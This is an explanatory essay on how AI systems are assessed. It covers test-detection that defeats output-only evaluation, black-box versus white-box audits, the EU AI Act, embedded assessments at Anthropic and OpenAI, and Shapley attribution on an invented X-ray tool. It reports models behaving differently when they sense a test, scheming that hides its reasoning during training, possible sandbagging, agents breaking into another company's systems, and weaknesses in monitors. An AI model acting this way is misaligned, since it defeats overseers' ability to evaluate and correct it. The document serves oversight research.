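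A careful agent avoids the lava everywhere. A dependent agent uses the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A shortcut-taking agent follows the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky route to save steps. All three could pass every test with plenty of guardrails. By the rule of three, 1,000 such tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, yet the shortcut-taking agent would take the risky route in about half of the real layouts. Another million tests with guardrails would lower the bound without changing how the agent behaves in real layouts.

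Santos-Grueiro states the problem in general terms. Let θ be a complete hypothesis about how a system behaves, including in situations that nobody has tested, and let θ' be a different one. Let D be any set of data that a particular evaluation could produce, and P_θ(D) the probability of getting that data if θ is true. Suppose that for every possible D,

P_θ(D) = P_θ'(D).

If θ and θ' give the same responses to the same inputs and cues, no output test within that evaluation can tell the two hypotheses apart. To find the probability of a test record, we multiply the probability that the tester sends each input by the probability that the system gives each response, then average over the cues that the system might receive about the test. All of these probabilities are the same for θ and θ', so every record is equally likely under both.

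The result is true, but it follows almost immediately from one of its assumptions, that some pair of hypotheses agrees in every tested situation and disagrees elsewhere. It would also hold for systems other than AI. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that these ideas are well established in statistics and says that the theorem is not "a universal impossibility result". The paper usefully applies them to systems that can detect signs of a test, where collecting more data of the same kind does not help determine which hypothesis is true.

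The theorem also covers only a fixed set of tests. A tester who removed the guardrails would probably catch the shortcut-taking agent within a few layouts, just as Pfungst exposed Hans's method by giving him blinders. The problem becomes serious when testers do not know which cue matters or cannot remove it. The theorem applies equally to a system that is not deceptive but has come to depend on some regular feature of the tests, such as the portable-scanner marker in the vendor's X-rays.

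The theorem shows that a misleading system is possible, but not how likely one is. Santos-Grueiro also built a language model that complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled a test and behaved differently when the signal was less direct. This confirms that such a model can exist, but because it was built for that purpose, it is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. To judge that, an assessor needs other evidence, such as whether similar models have behaved differently under test. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment is a reason to take the possibility more seriously for that model than for a tool that only sorts images.

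Making tests look more like real use reduces the problem, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use when the system receives little information about which situation it is in. In a simple version, tests and real use are equally common, and an ideal guesser sees everything the system sees and has to say which of the two it comes from. Random guessing would give the correct answer 50% of the time. If the ideal guesser is right 55% of the time, no response can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests.

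That is reassuring for common errors but much less so for catastrophic ones, because a response that never appears in tests could still occur 10% of the time in use. To guarantee a rate below 1 in 10,000 in this way, testers would have to make tests and use so similar that the guesser was right no more than 50.005% of the time.

### Whether auditors need to know the cause

Casper and colleagues conclude from problems like these that auditors cannot examine an AI system rigorously if they see only its outputs, and that they should also have access to its internals and development records. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms using only inputs and outputs, disagrees. In *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe, she responds to their objections one by one and argues that auditors should find out whether a system is harming people and leave the causes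 to whoever has to fix the system.

Casper and colleagues argue that a system has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones are worth trying. O'Neil replies that she does not guess but uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for a system that has been making decisions about loans or jobs for years. It does not help with an unreleased model, and historical data can reveal only harms that have already happened.

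They also object that auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. For example, a company might put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous requests. If the whole system passes an audit, O'Neil would say that the auditor's job is done, which seems right as long as the filter stays in place. But if the company later sells the model without the filter, or somebody steals the model, the audit will not have tested the version people are now using.

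They disagree most sharply about bias. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased, and that developers who know the tests can adjust the system's outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil answers that an auditor doesn't need to care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. She is right if "consistently" includes passing under new conditions, but nobody has observed those conditions yet. For instance, the hypothetical X-ray tool's reliance on the marker would matter only once the tool moved to a new hospital.

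O'Neil cites an algorithm sold by Optum, an American health company, as a case where it took an audit to discover that Black patients were treated badly. The algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores than their illness warranted. Comparing the scores with the patients' actual health was enough to reveal the harm, which supports her view. But fixing it required knowing that the algorithm predicted costs, and a hospital deciding whether to trust the next version would also want to know what that version predicts.

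Both sides have an interest in the outcome. O'Neil sells the kind of audit she defends, and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. The two sides also address partly different problems. O'Neil mostly describes systems that already make decisions about people, where harms are common enough to count, while Casper and his co-authors are especially concerned with advanced models and with failures that ordinary tests miss.

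### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that testing whether a medical AI system works is more important than explaining how it works. Doctors already treat drugs this way. They used aspirin long before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, because experience and trials have shown that it helps. London also thinks that theories about why a treatment works are often less reliable than careful tests of whether it does. He warns that if people put explanation ahead of testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning).

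One objection to comparing AI systems with drugs is that researchers can often expect a drug that worked in a trial to work in similar patients elsewhere, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen include this objection in their review and respond that it is really about the training data and how developers tested the model. A doctor can ask which patients the data covered without knowing how the model reached a particular answer. They add that a plausible explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. This response defends London's position only if buyers can get information about the data.

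Theunissen and Browning argue that neither an accuracy score nor an explanation of a single output gives doctors enough reason to rely on a system. They want what they call an *institutional explanation*, in which the people responsible for the system describe what they built it to do, how they tested it, which patients it suits and who will correct its mistakes. For example, a doctor who knows that a skin-cancer tool learned mainly from pictures of light-skinned people has good reason to be careful when using it on darker-skinned patients. An institutional explanation is process evidence because it concerns how the tool was developed, even though providing it doesn't require examining the model's internal workings.

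Other critics of London think patients are entitled to reasons even when a system is accurate. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) discuss algorithms that help decide who receives a liver transplant. They agree that accuracy matters because it helps scarce organs do the most good, but they also think a fair procedure must be open to scrutiny, free of bias and accountable to the people it affects. If a hospital passes over a patient and nobody can say why, the patient cannot challenge the decision or find out whether it was arbitrary.

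More accurate testing cannot answer this argument, because the patient objects to how the hospital treats people and would still object if the algorithm never made a mistake. It is less clear how detailed the reasons must be. A hospital could tell patients that livers go to those with the best predicted survival, describe the evidence behind the predictions and let them correct errors in their records. Some patients would accept that as a reason, while others would want to know which facts about them had lowered their score. The hospital's reasons must also be true, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the model relied on.

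Rueda and colleagues accept that some systems may be both accurate and explainable, so the choice between the two need not be permanent. They also give advice on when to consider using systems that nobody can explain. Their argument applies most strongly where a decision denies someone a scarce good. The hypothetical X-ray tool has a milder effect, because each patient it flags moves ahead of someone else but the radiologist eventually reads every image.

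Human judgement is opaque too. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters imagines a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to deposits in the brain, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. But irrelevant features may have influenced her without her knowledge, and nobody can list everything that produced her conclusion. If we trusted only people whose thinking was fully transparent, we could not trust any scientist, so Peters thinks full transparency may be too much to require of AI.

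We should ask for more than accuracy. Peters thinks developers should also validate and monitor their systems, work with experts in the field and use several methods to check which features influence an output. The comparison with the radiologist supports this, since her hospital knows how she trained and her colleagues can question her. AI is riskier in one respect, because every hospital that uses the same model may make the same mistake, while radiologists at different hospitals tend to make different ones.

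Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among the 34 publications they reviewed, and no movement towards one over time. They think many supporters of explanation wrongly assume that an unexplained system will make decisions by itself. They find the case against such autonomous use compelling, but are more open to a system that only adds to the other evidence a doctor has.

### Which claims outputs can support

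*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence that can support them. It defines behavioural evidence as what testers learn from outputs, and mechanistic evidence as what researchers learn from a model's internal computation.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
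| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Their reasoning about hidden objectives resembles Santos-Grueiro's. A model that conceals an objective during tests can leave the same record as a model that never had it. They call a safety claim *fragile* if independent assessors cannot reproduce the check or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports, though a fragile claim may still be true.

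The researchers apply this idea to 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments for governing AI. In all seven that they examine most closely, outside assessors lack the access to verify some of the claims. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, comes closest to being fully verifiable because it breaks broad principles into specific questions and tests. These ratings depend partly on the researchers' judgement about what access outsiders can normally get.

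Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs. If the company sells tools for examining models, it would profit from rules that required mechanistic evidence, so the proposal warrants the same caution as O'Neil's defence of her own audits. The paper accepts that output tests are often adequate for narrow claims with moderate consequences. It also accepts that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to settle the hardest claims by themselves, so claims marked "Needed" in the last column may require other evidence as well.

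The upper half of the table needs two qualifications. A test of bias or robustness is enough only if it resembles real use, and the vendor's X-ray test did not. Success on a task usually shows that a model has a capability, but not if the model copied the answer, as some did on SWE-bench. Even a claim about a capability can therefore require some evidence of how the model produced its answer.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder, and the table has no row for it. If a model fails to break into a test computer, it may be unable to do so, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have held back. Repeating the test with better instructions and tools can make poor instructions a less likely explanation. To rule out that the model held back, assessors would need to know that it was trying, and they can't tell that from a low score.

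One clear incident can refute the claim that a model never deceives its users, but no number of clean tests can prove it. An assessor who cannot verify such a claim may be able to replace it with a narrower one about what the system can do. The hospital, for instance, does not have to prove that its X-ray tool has no hidden objective if it can show that the tool can only reorder the queue and that a radiologist reads every image before the end of the day.

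## Getting access to the process

An assessor who needs evidence of how a system produces its outputs usually has to get it from the company that built the system. Casper and colleagues divide the access a company can grant into levels, each of which allows different tests.

An assessor with *black-box* access can choose inputs and see outputs. This is enough for benchmarks, for a trial like the one on the hospital's 50 urgent images, and for attacks by trial and error. The assessor can also develop an attack using a different model whose internals are public, then try it on the model being assessed.

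*Grey-box* access adds some of the system's internal values, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words before it picks one. A tester might want to know whether users could persuade a model to give dangerous instructions. If the model refuses 100 differently worded requests, a tester with black-box access sees only refusals and has little idea what to try next. The probabilities might show that one wording raised the chance of a first word that begins a compliant answer from 0.1% to 2%, so the tester could try variations of that wording.

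*White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the values its units compute for a particular input) and its gradients. Gradients show how much a slight change to each number in the input or the model would change the output. Without white-box access, a tester measuring this for an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 points would have to alter one point at a time and run the tool about a million times. With it, the tester can get all million values from one calculation that takes about as much computation as a few runs. This makes it much faster to search for inputs that cause failures.

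White-box assessors can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. If a model refuses to describe a dangerous procedure but describes it well after a short round of fine-tuning, it probably had the knowledge already. Anyone who stole the weights could extract that knowledge the same way.

Developers fear that an assessor given the weights might copy them. Casper and colleagues therefore describe *de facto white-box* access, in which the assessor can run any analysis through the developer's systems but cannot take the model away. This arrangement allows every technique they list except copying the weights.

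*Outside-the-box* access means access to information about how the developer built, tested and used the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It is separate from the other levels, so an assessor could have all of the X-ray tool's weights without knowing which hospitals supplied the training images, or know the hospitals without being able to run the tool. The information can range from a short summary of the model to complete records of its training and testing.

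Companies have resisted deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI law, that there would always be better ways, such as auditing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that source code often reveals little about a neural network, but auditing inputs and outputs does not examine the network's weights either.

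Which records are needed depends on the claim. The last three rows of this table draw on *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

| Claim | What would help to check it | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| The invented X-ray tool flags at least 85% of this hospital's urgent images | The hospital's own images and the tool's outputs | Black-box |
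| The vendor did not train the tool on its test images | Lists of the training and test images | Outside-the-box |
| The hospital is using the version that the vendor tested | Version history, and a version number in every log entry | Outside-the-box |
| Safety training has not merely hidden a dangerous skill | Fine-tuning of the model | White-box or de facto white-box |
| Training did not reward deception | Copies of the model saved during training, the training tasks and their scoring rules | White-box and outside-the-box |
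| The developer monitors what its own AI agents do | Share of activity monitored, rules for exemptions, agents' transcripts, live tests of the monitors | Outside-the-box, plus access to internal systems |
| Staff review warnings quickly enough to prevent harm | Incident logs, review queues, rules for discarding warnings | Outside-the-box |

### What a hospital or bank can ask for

Ordinary buyers rarely get the weights of a commercial product, and few hospitals employ anyone who could study them. Records are easier to obtain, and the vendor may already have the most useful ones.

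The hospital in the invented example should ask the vendor which kinds of scanner its images came from and what the results were for each kind. Suppose the vendor tested the tool on 1,000 urgent images, and it flagged 840 of the 850 from portable scanners but only 60 of the 150 from fixed scanners. The total is 900 out of 1,000, which is the 90% in the vendor's brochure. A hospital whose scanners leave no portable marker should expect a rate closer to the 40% for fixed scanners.

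The hospital should also ask which sites supplied the test images and whether the same sites supplied training images. If they did, the test is little evidence of how the tool will perform at a new site. A bank that buys a tool for predicting who will repay a loan needs to know whose repayment records the vendor used. Lenders find out whether people repay only by lending to them, so the records may be of little use for predicting repayment by the kinds of applicants whom earlier lenders turned away.

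Version history matters because a vendor may replace the model after the buyer has tested it. The hospital can require notice of every update and keep its 50 trial images to run through each new version. It should compare the results image by image, because two versions that each flag 45 of the 50 could still disagree about as many as ten patients.

The buyer can collect other records itself. For each image, the hospital could record the time, the tool's version and score, the scanner, whether the tool flagged the image, when a radiologist opened it and what the radiologist found. After a year it would have about 500 urgent cases to study instead of 50, and could see whether the misses came mostly from one scanner or began after a particular update. If the tool runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may be the only one with the scores, so the contract should specify who keeps the records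 and for how long.

If the vendor won't provide a breakdown by scanner, for whatever reason, the hospital should rely only on its own trial for this point.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, usually the vendor, to give the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, information it might otherwise have to negotiate for. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. This includes much of what the invented hospital wants to know, although the hospital and the vendor could disagree about what is "appropriate". The article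 doesn't entitle a buyer to the training images or the weights.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. These measures can limit the damage from a wrong output, but they provide little evidence about how the system produced it.

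Article 86 lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person asking. A bank that refused someone a loan, for example, may not be able to explain much if it never obtained records from its vendor.

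Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The bank could rely on Article 13 from December 2027, but the invented hospital would probably have to wait until August 2028.

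Article 86 covers only Annex III uses. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but it is unclear whether a tool that reorders a queue of X-rays would count. It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date has passed, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, but it depends on that chapter's rules for which systems are high-risk. A rejected borrower who invoked it before December 2027 might face a dispute about whether it applied yet.

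### Problems that tests of the finished model can miss

The largest AI developers pose a different access problem, because much of the risk can arise before they release a model, or even if they never release it. Outside assessors have mostly tested their models by sending inputs and receiving outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models, which leaves out much of how the company trains and uses them.

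During training, a developer often has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from Apollo Research about *scheming*, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. A test of the finished model would then miss them, but someone with *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training) could see the signs rise and fall and examine what the developer did in between.

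Some evidence for this comes from real training runs. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. This shows that such behaviour can change a great deal during training, but not that it later became hidden. Anthropic reported a configuration error that made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. The error could have taught the model to write reasoning that earned rewards instead of reasoning that helped a reader detect problems. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering the error from the model's answers, but would have seen it in the training configuration.

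Apollo Research (2026) also gives evaluation awareness as a reason for white-box access. It further argues for involving outsiders because they can examine sensitive material and publish only their conclusion, and can apply what they learn about scheming at several developers.

Internal use creates other risks that tests of a finished model may miss. Developers use their own AI agents to write code and run experiments, and these agents sometimes have access to important systems and fewer restrictions than customers' agents. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of certain agent traffic went unmonitored. But it did not run its monitors for the model's written reasoning on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An assessor would have had to ask which activities the percentage covered.

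### Seven questions about embedded assessments

In an *embedded assessment*, an outside assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR has since published a report on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also revealed new weaknesses.

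Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors need to settle. On what assessors should examine, they list three things as a minimum: how the developer monitors its agents, what prevents those agents from going beyond their tasks, and whether its models show signs of deception or similar behaviour during and after training. They know of no embedded assessment that has tried to examine what keeps agents within their tasks. Doing so would require details of the developer's defences, which the developer has good reason to protect.

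Assessors can test systems directly, question staff and read internal documents. Each method can correct the others. For example, a document might give a monitor's success rate, a live test might produce a lower one, and an engineer might explain that the hardest cases were left out of the official figure. But staff may be more guarded when an assessor is present, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

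Assessors and developers also need to settle how long an assessment lasts and when it takes place. Assessors could stay for a fixed period, until they have answered their questions, or permanently. A fixed period is easier to plan, but the developer may change its systems soon after they leave. Visits could follow a schedule, follow an incident or come without warning. A developer that chooses the timing may invite assessors only when it expects a good report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, as at American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. They also suggest that assessors who work elsewhere should review the findings, because people who work beside a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them.

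The fifth question is what the terms of the agreement should be. Assessors need protection from lawsuits over honest work and a right to request further access, while the developer needs to protect its secrets. Leaks are a real danger. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Company laptops and a waiting period before assessors may join a competitor would reduce the risk. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

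Sixth, the two sides must agree on what to publish. They could publish nothing, confirm only that an assessment took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. Some developers might accept an assessment more readily if they could block publication altogether, but then the public would mostly see favourable reports.

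A developer may still ignore a serious finding. The paper recommends making a senior employee responsible for the response and taking unresolved concerns to the board. It also recommends adding a government body for the most serious cases as embedded assessments mature. An employee or board can still decide to do nothing, so escalation depends on people with the authority to act and some independence from management.

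All of this would take time and skilled staff, and few organisations can do the work. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the costs. The pilots support this view on monitoring, since assessors found real weaknesses within weeks. There is much less evidence about whether outsiders can judge a developer's training methods.

### METR's access at Anthropic

The first large arrangement followed in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing access" in September. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information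 with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the information.

Accounts differ on what METR is allowed to see. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says that METR may have to leave these subjects out of its reports, and refers only to "certain" architecture details. This matters because a model's architecture can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. METR can reach its own conclusion about that if it can study the architecture, even if it can't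 publish the details, but otherwise it has to trust Anthropic's account.

METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals as METR.

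### OpenAI's agreements and the objections to them

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised assessors employee-like access in September. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

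The newsletter thezvi quotes much of OpenAI's announcement and Apollo Research's own account. Apollo Research has the most fully described role, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
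- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, behaviour that its monitors flagged, and records of changes to training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

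Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

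METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment covers less than METR had proposed.

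Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include examining how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi says the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

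Critics said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff exchange messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter an employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially.

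Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. They may hold a grudge, but they knew the work first-hand. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a way to obtain official statements about things they learned informally.

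This reply answers only part of the criticism, because the lack of an agreed standard does not explain why the arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. There was also a published proposal for a standard, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. It calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees and for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Some signatories work for assessment organisations, including Transluce and METR, so the proposal also serves their interests. OpenAI may still have a legitimate reason to keep assessors out of Slack, because the channels could contain personal information and commercial plans alongside safety discussions.

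The restrictions make some claims harder to investigate than others. Apollo Research can rely largely on checkpoints, training data and rewards to investigate whether training encouraged covert behaviour. But to find out whether models have attempted it during internal use, Apollo may need to talk to an engineer who noticed something odd that the monitors missed. If that engineer is not on the approved list, OpenAI will learn of the conversation before it properly begins.

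### Reporting what the assessor could not see

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For example, "We found no sign of deception" is stronger evidence if the auditors spent four months with a model's training records than if they spent a week sending it questions.

METR followed some useful practices in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) lists the kinds of nonpublic evidence it received (existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees) and tries to mark the conclusions that rest on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave certain nonpublic evidence out of its report, so readers know not to treat METR's silence on that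 matter as approval.

Reports also need to explain their redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report does not mark every place where METR removed supporting context. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, though that is easier than trusting the company being assessed.

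An assessor should state each limit next to the claim it affects, because readers may not connect a general warning at the front of a report with a particular finding later. It also helps to distinguish between information the assessor requested but did not receive and information nobody requested. The hospital in the invented example could write: "Version 2.1 flagged 45 of 50 consecutive urgent images from our scanners. We asked the vendor for its results by scanner type and did not receive them. We have not tested the tool on any other scanner, and we do not know which features of an image it relies on."

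## Explaining a single prediction

Even without the vendor's records, a buyer who can submit images to a tool and read its scores can investigate why one image received its score. An *attribution* method divides responsibility for one output among the parts of the input, such as the regions of an X-ray or the facts in a loan application. A *counterfactual test* changes one part of the input and measures how much the output changes.

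Many image tools come with a *saliency map*, or heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the score. A common kind uses gradients, so making one requires white-box access, though a vendor can supply a finished map with each output. Other methods need only the tool's scores for altered versions of the image. A tool that reports only "flag" or "no flag" may not show a fall in the score from 0.85 to 0.55, so the hospital in the invented example should ask for the scores.

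### Shapley values for one X-ray

Suppose the vendor of the invented tool takes an urgent X-ray from the hospital that supplied its test images. The X-ray shows both a lung finding, such as a collapsed lung, and the portable-scanner marker. The vendor edits the image to remove one or both of these cues and records the tool's scores.

| What the image contains (invented figures) | Score |
|---|---|
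| Neither cue | 0.05 |
| Lung finding only | 0.25 |
| Marker only | 0.65 |
| Both cues | 0.85 |

The two cues together raise the score by 0.80. The vendor could divide this rise between them by adding the cues one at a time and crediting each with the increase it brings, but the credit might depend on which cue came first. The *Shapley value* averages each cue's credit over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game, and SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies it to AI models.

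Let N be the set of all n cues, and let v(S) be the score when only the cues in the set S are present. The Shapley value of cue i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of cues that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of cues in S. The second bracket is the rise in the score when cue i joins the cues in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those cues come before i.

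Two cues can come in only two orders, so the first bracket is always 1/2:

- Lung finding: 1/2 × (0.25 − 0.05) + 1/2 × (0.85 − 0.65) = 0.20
- Marker: 1/2 × (0.65 − 0.05) + 1/2 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.60

Shapley values always add up to the total rise, here 0.80, and the marker accounts for three quarters of it.

In this image, each cue adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. When a cue's effect depends on the other cue, averaging can hide that dependence. Suppose one image scores 0.85 with either cue or both, another scores 0.85 only with both, and each scores 0.05 otherwise. The marker's Shapley value is 0.40 in both images, but removing it would change nothing in the first and lower the score by 0.80 in the second. When there are only a few cues, an assessor should therefore ask for the score for each combination of cues as well as the Shapley values.

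The number of combinations doubles with every added cue. An X-ray divided into 20 regions has more than a million combinations, so software usually tries a random sample and estimates the values from it.

### Masking the marker

A counterfactual test of the marker needs only two of the four scores. When the vendor masks the marker and leaves the lung finding visible, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.25. If the tool flags images that score 0.5 or more, it would not have flagged this patient without the marker.

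The vendor masked only the marker, so the marker must have caused most of the score, provided that the mask itself had no effect. The lung finding also contributed, but not enough to trigger the flag on its own. The flag was still correct because the case was urgent.

One image cannot show how often this happens, because the tool might flag a patient with a larger collapse whether or not the marker is there. The vendor could mask the marker in every flagged image that has one and count how many scores drop below 0.5. It could also add the marker to images of non-urgent patients and count how many the tool then flags. Neither test would show how the network combines the two cues or why training made it respond to the marker.

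A tool may use an image's side marker even if changing the marker leaves the score the same, because another cue may be enough by itself to produce that score. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, one image still scored nearly 99% after the researchers swapped its side marker.

Masking also requires someone to suspect the right cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can exploit cues in medical images that people do not notice. If a scanner leaves a faint grain across the whole picture, no patch can cover it without covering the lungs too. Attribution can also miss a network's sensitivity to geometric changes, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). If portable X-rays tended to be slightly tilted, a heatmap might not show that the tool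 responds to the tilt. The hospital could test for this by rotating some images and comparing the scores.

### What replaces a missing part

To remove the marker, the vendor has to put something in its place. In the example, the vendor used the surrounding background, so that the X-ray looked as if it came from a fixed scanner. Suppose the software instead filled the space with the same corner of other X-rays, chosen at random from the vendor's collection, and 60% of those carried the marker. The marker would then still be present 60% of the time.

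The average score for "lung finding only" would become 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.61, and the score for "neither cue" would become 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.41. The marker's Shapley value would fall from 0.60 to 0.24, slightly more than the lung finding's 0.20, even though the tool and the patient's X-ray had not changed.

Both calculations are correct. The 0.60 comes from comparing the X-ray with one that has no marker, and the 0.24 from comparing it with a typical X-ray from the vendor's collection. SHAP usually makes the second comparison, since it explains the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The buyer needs the 0.60 because the buyer's scanners never leave the marker.

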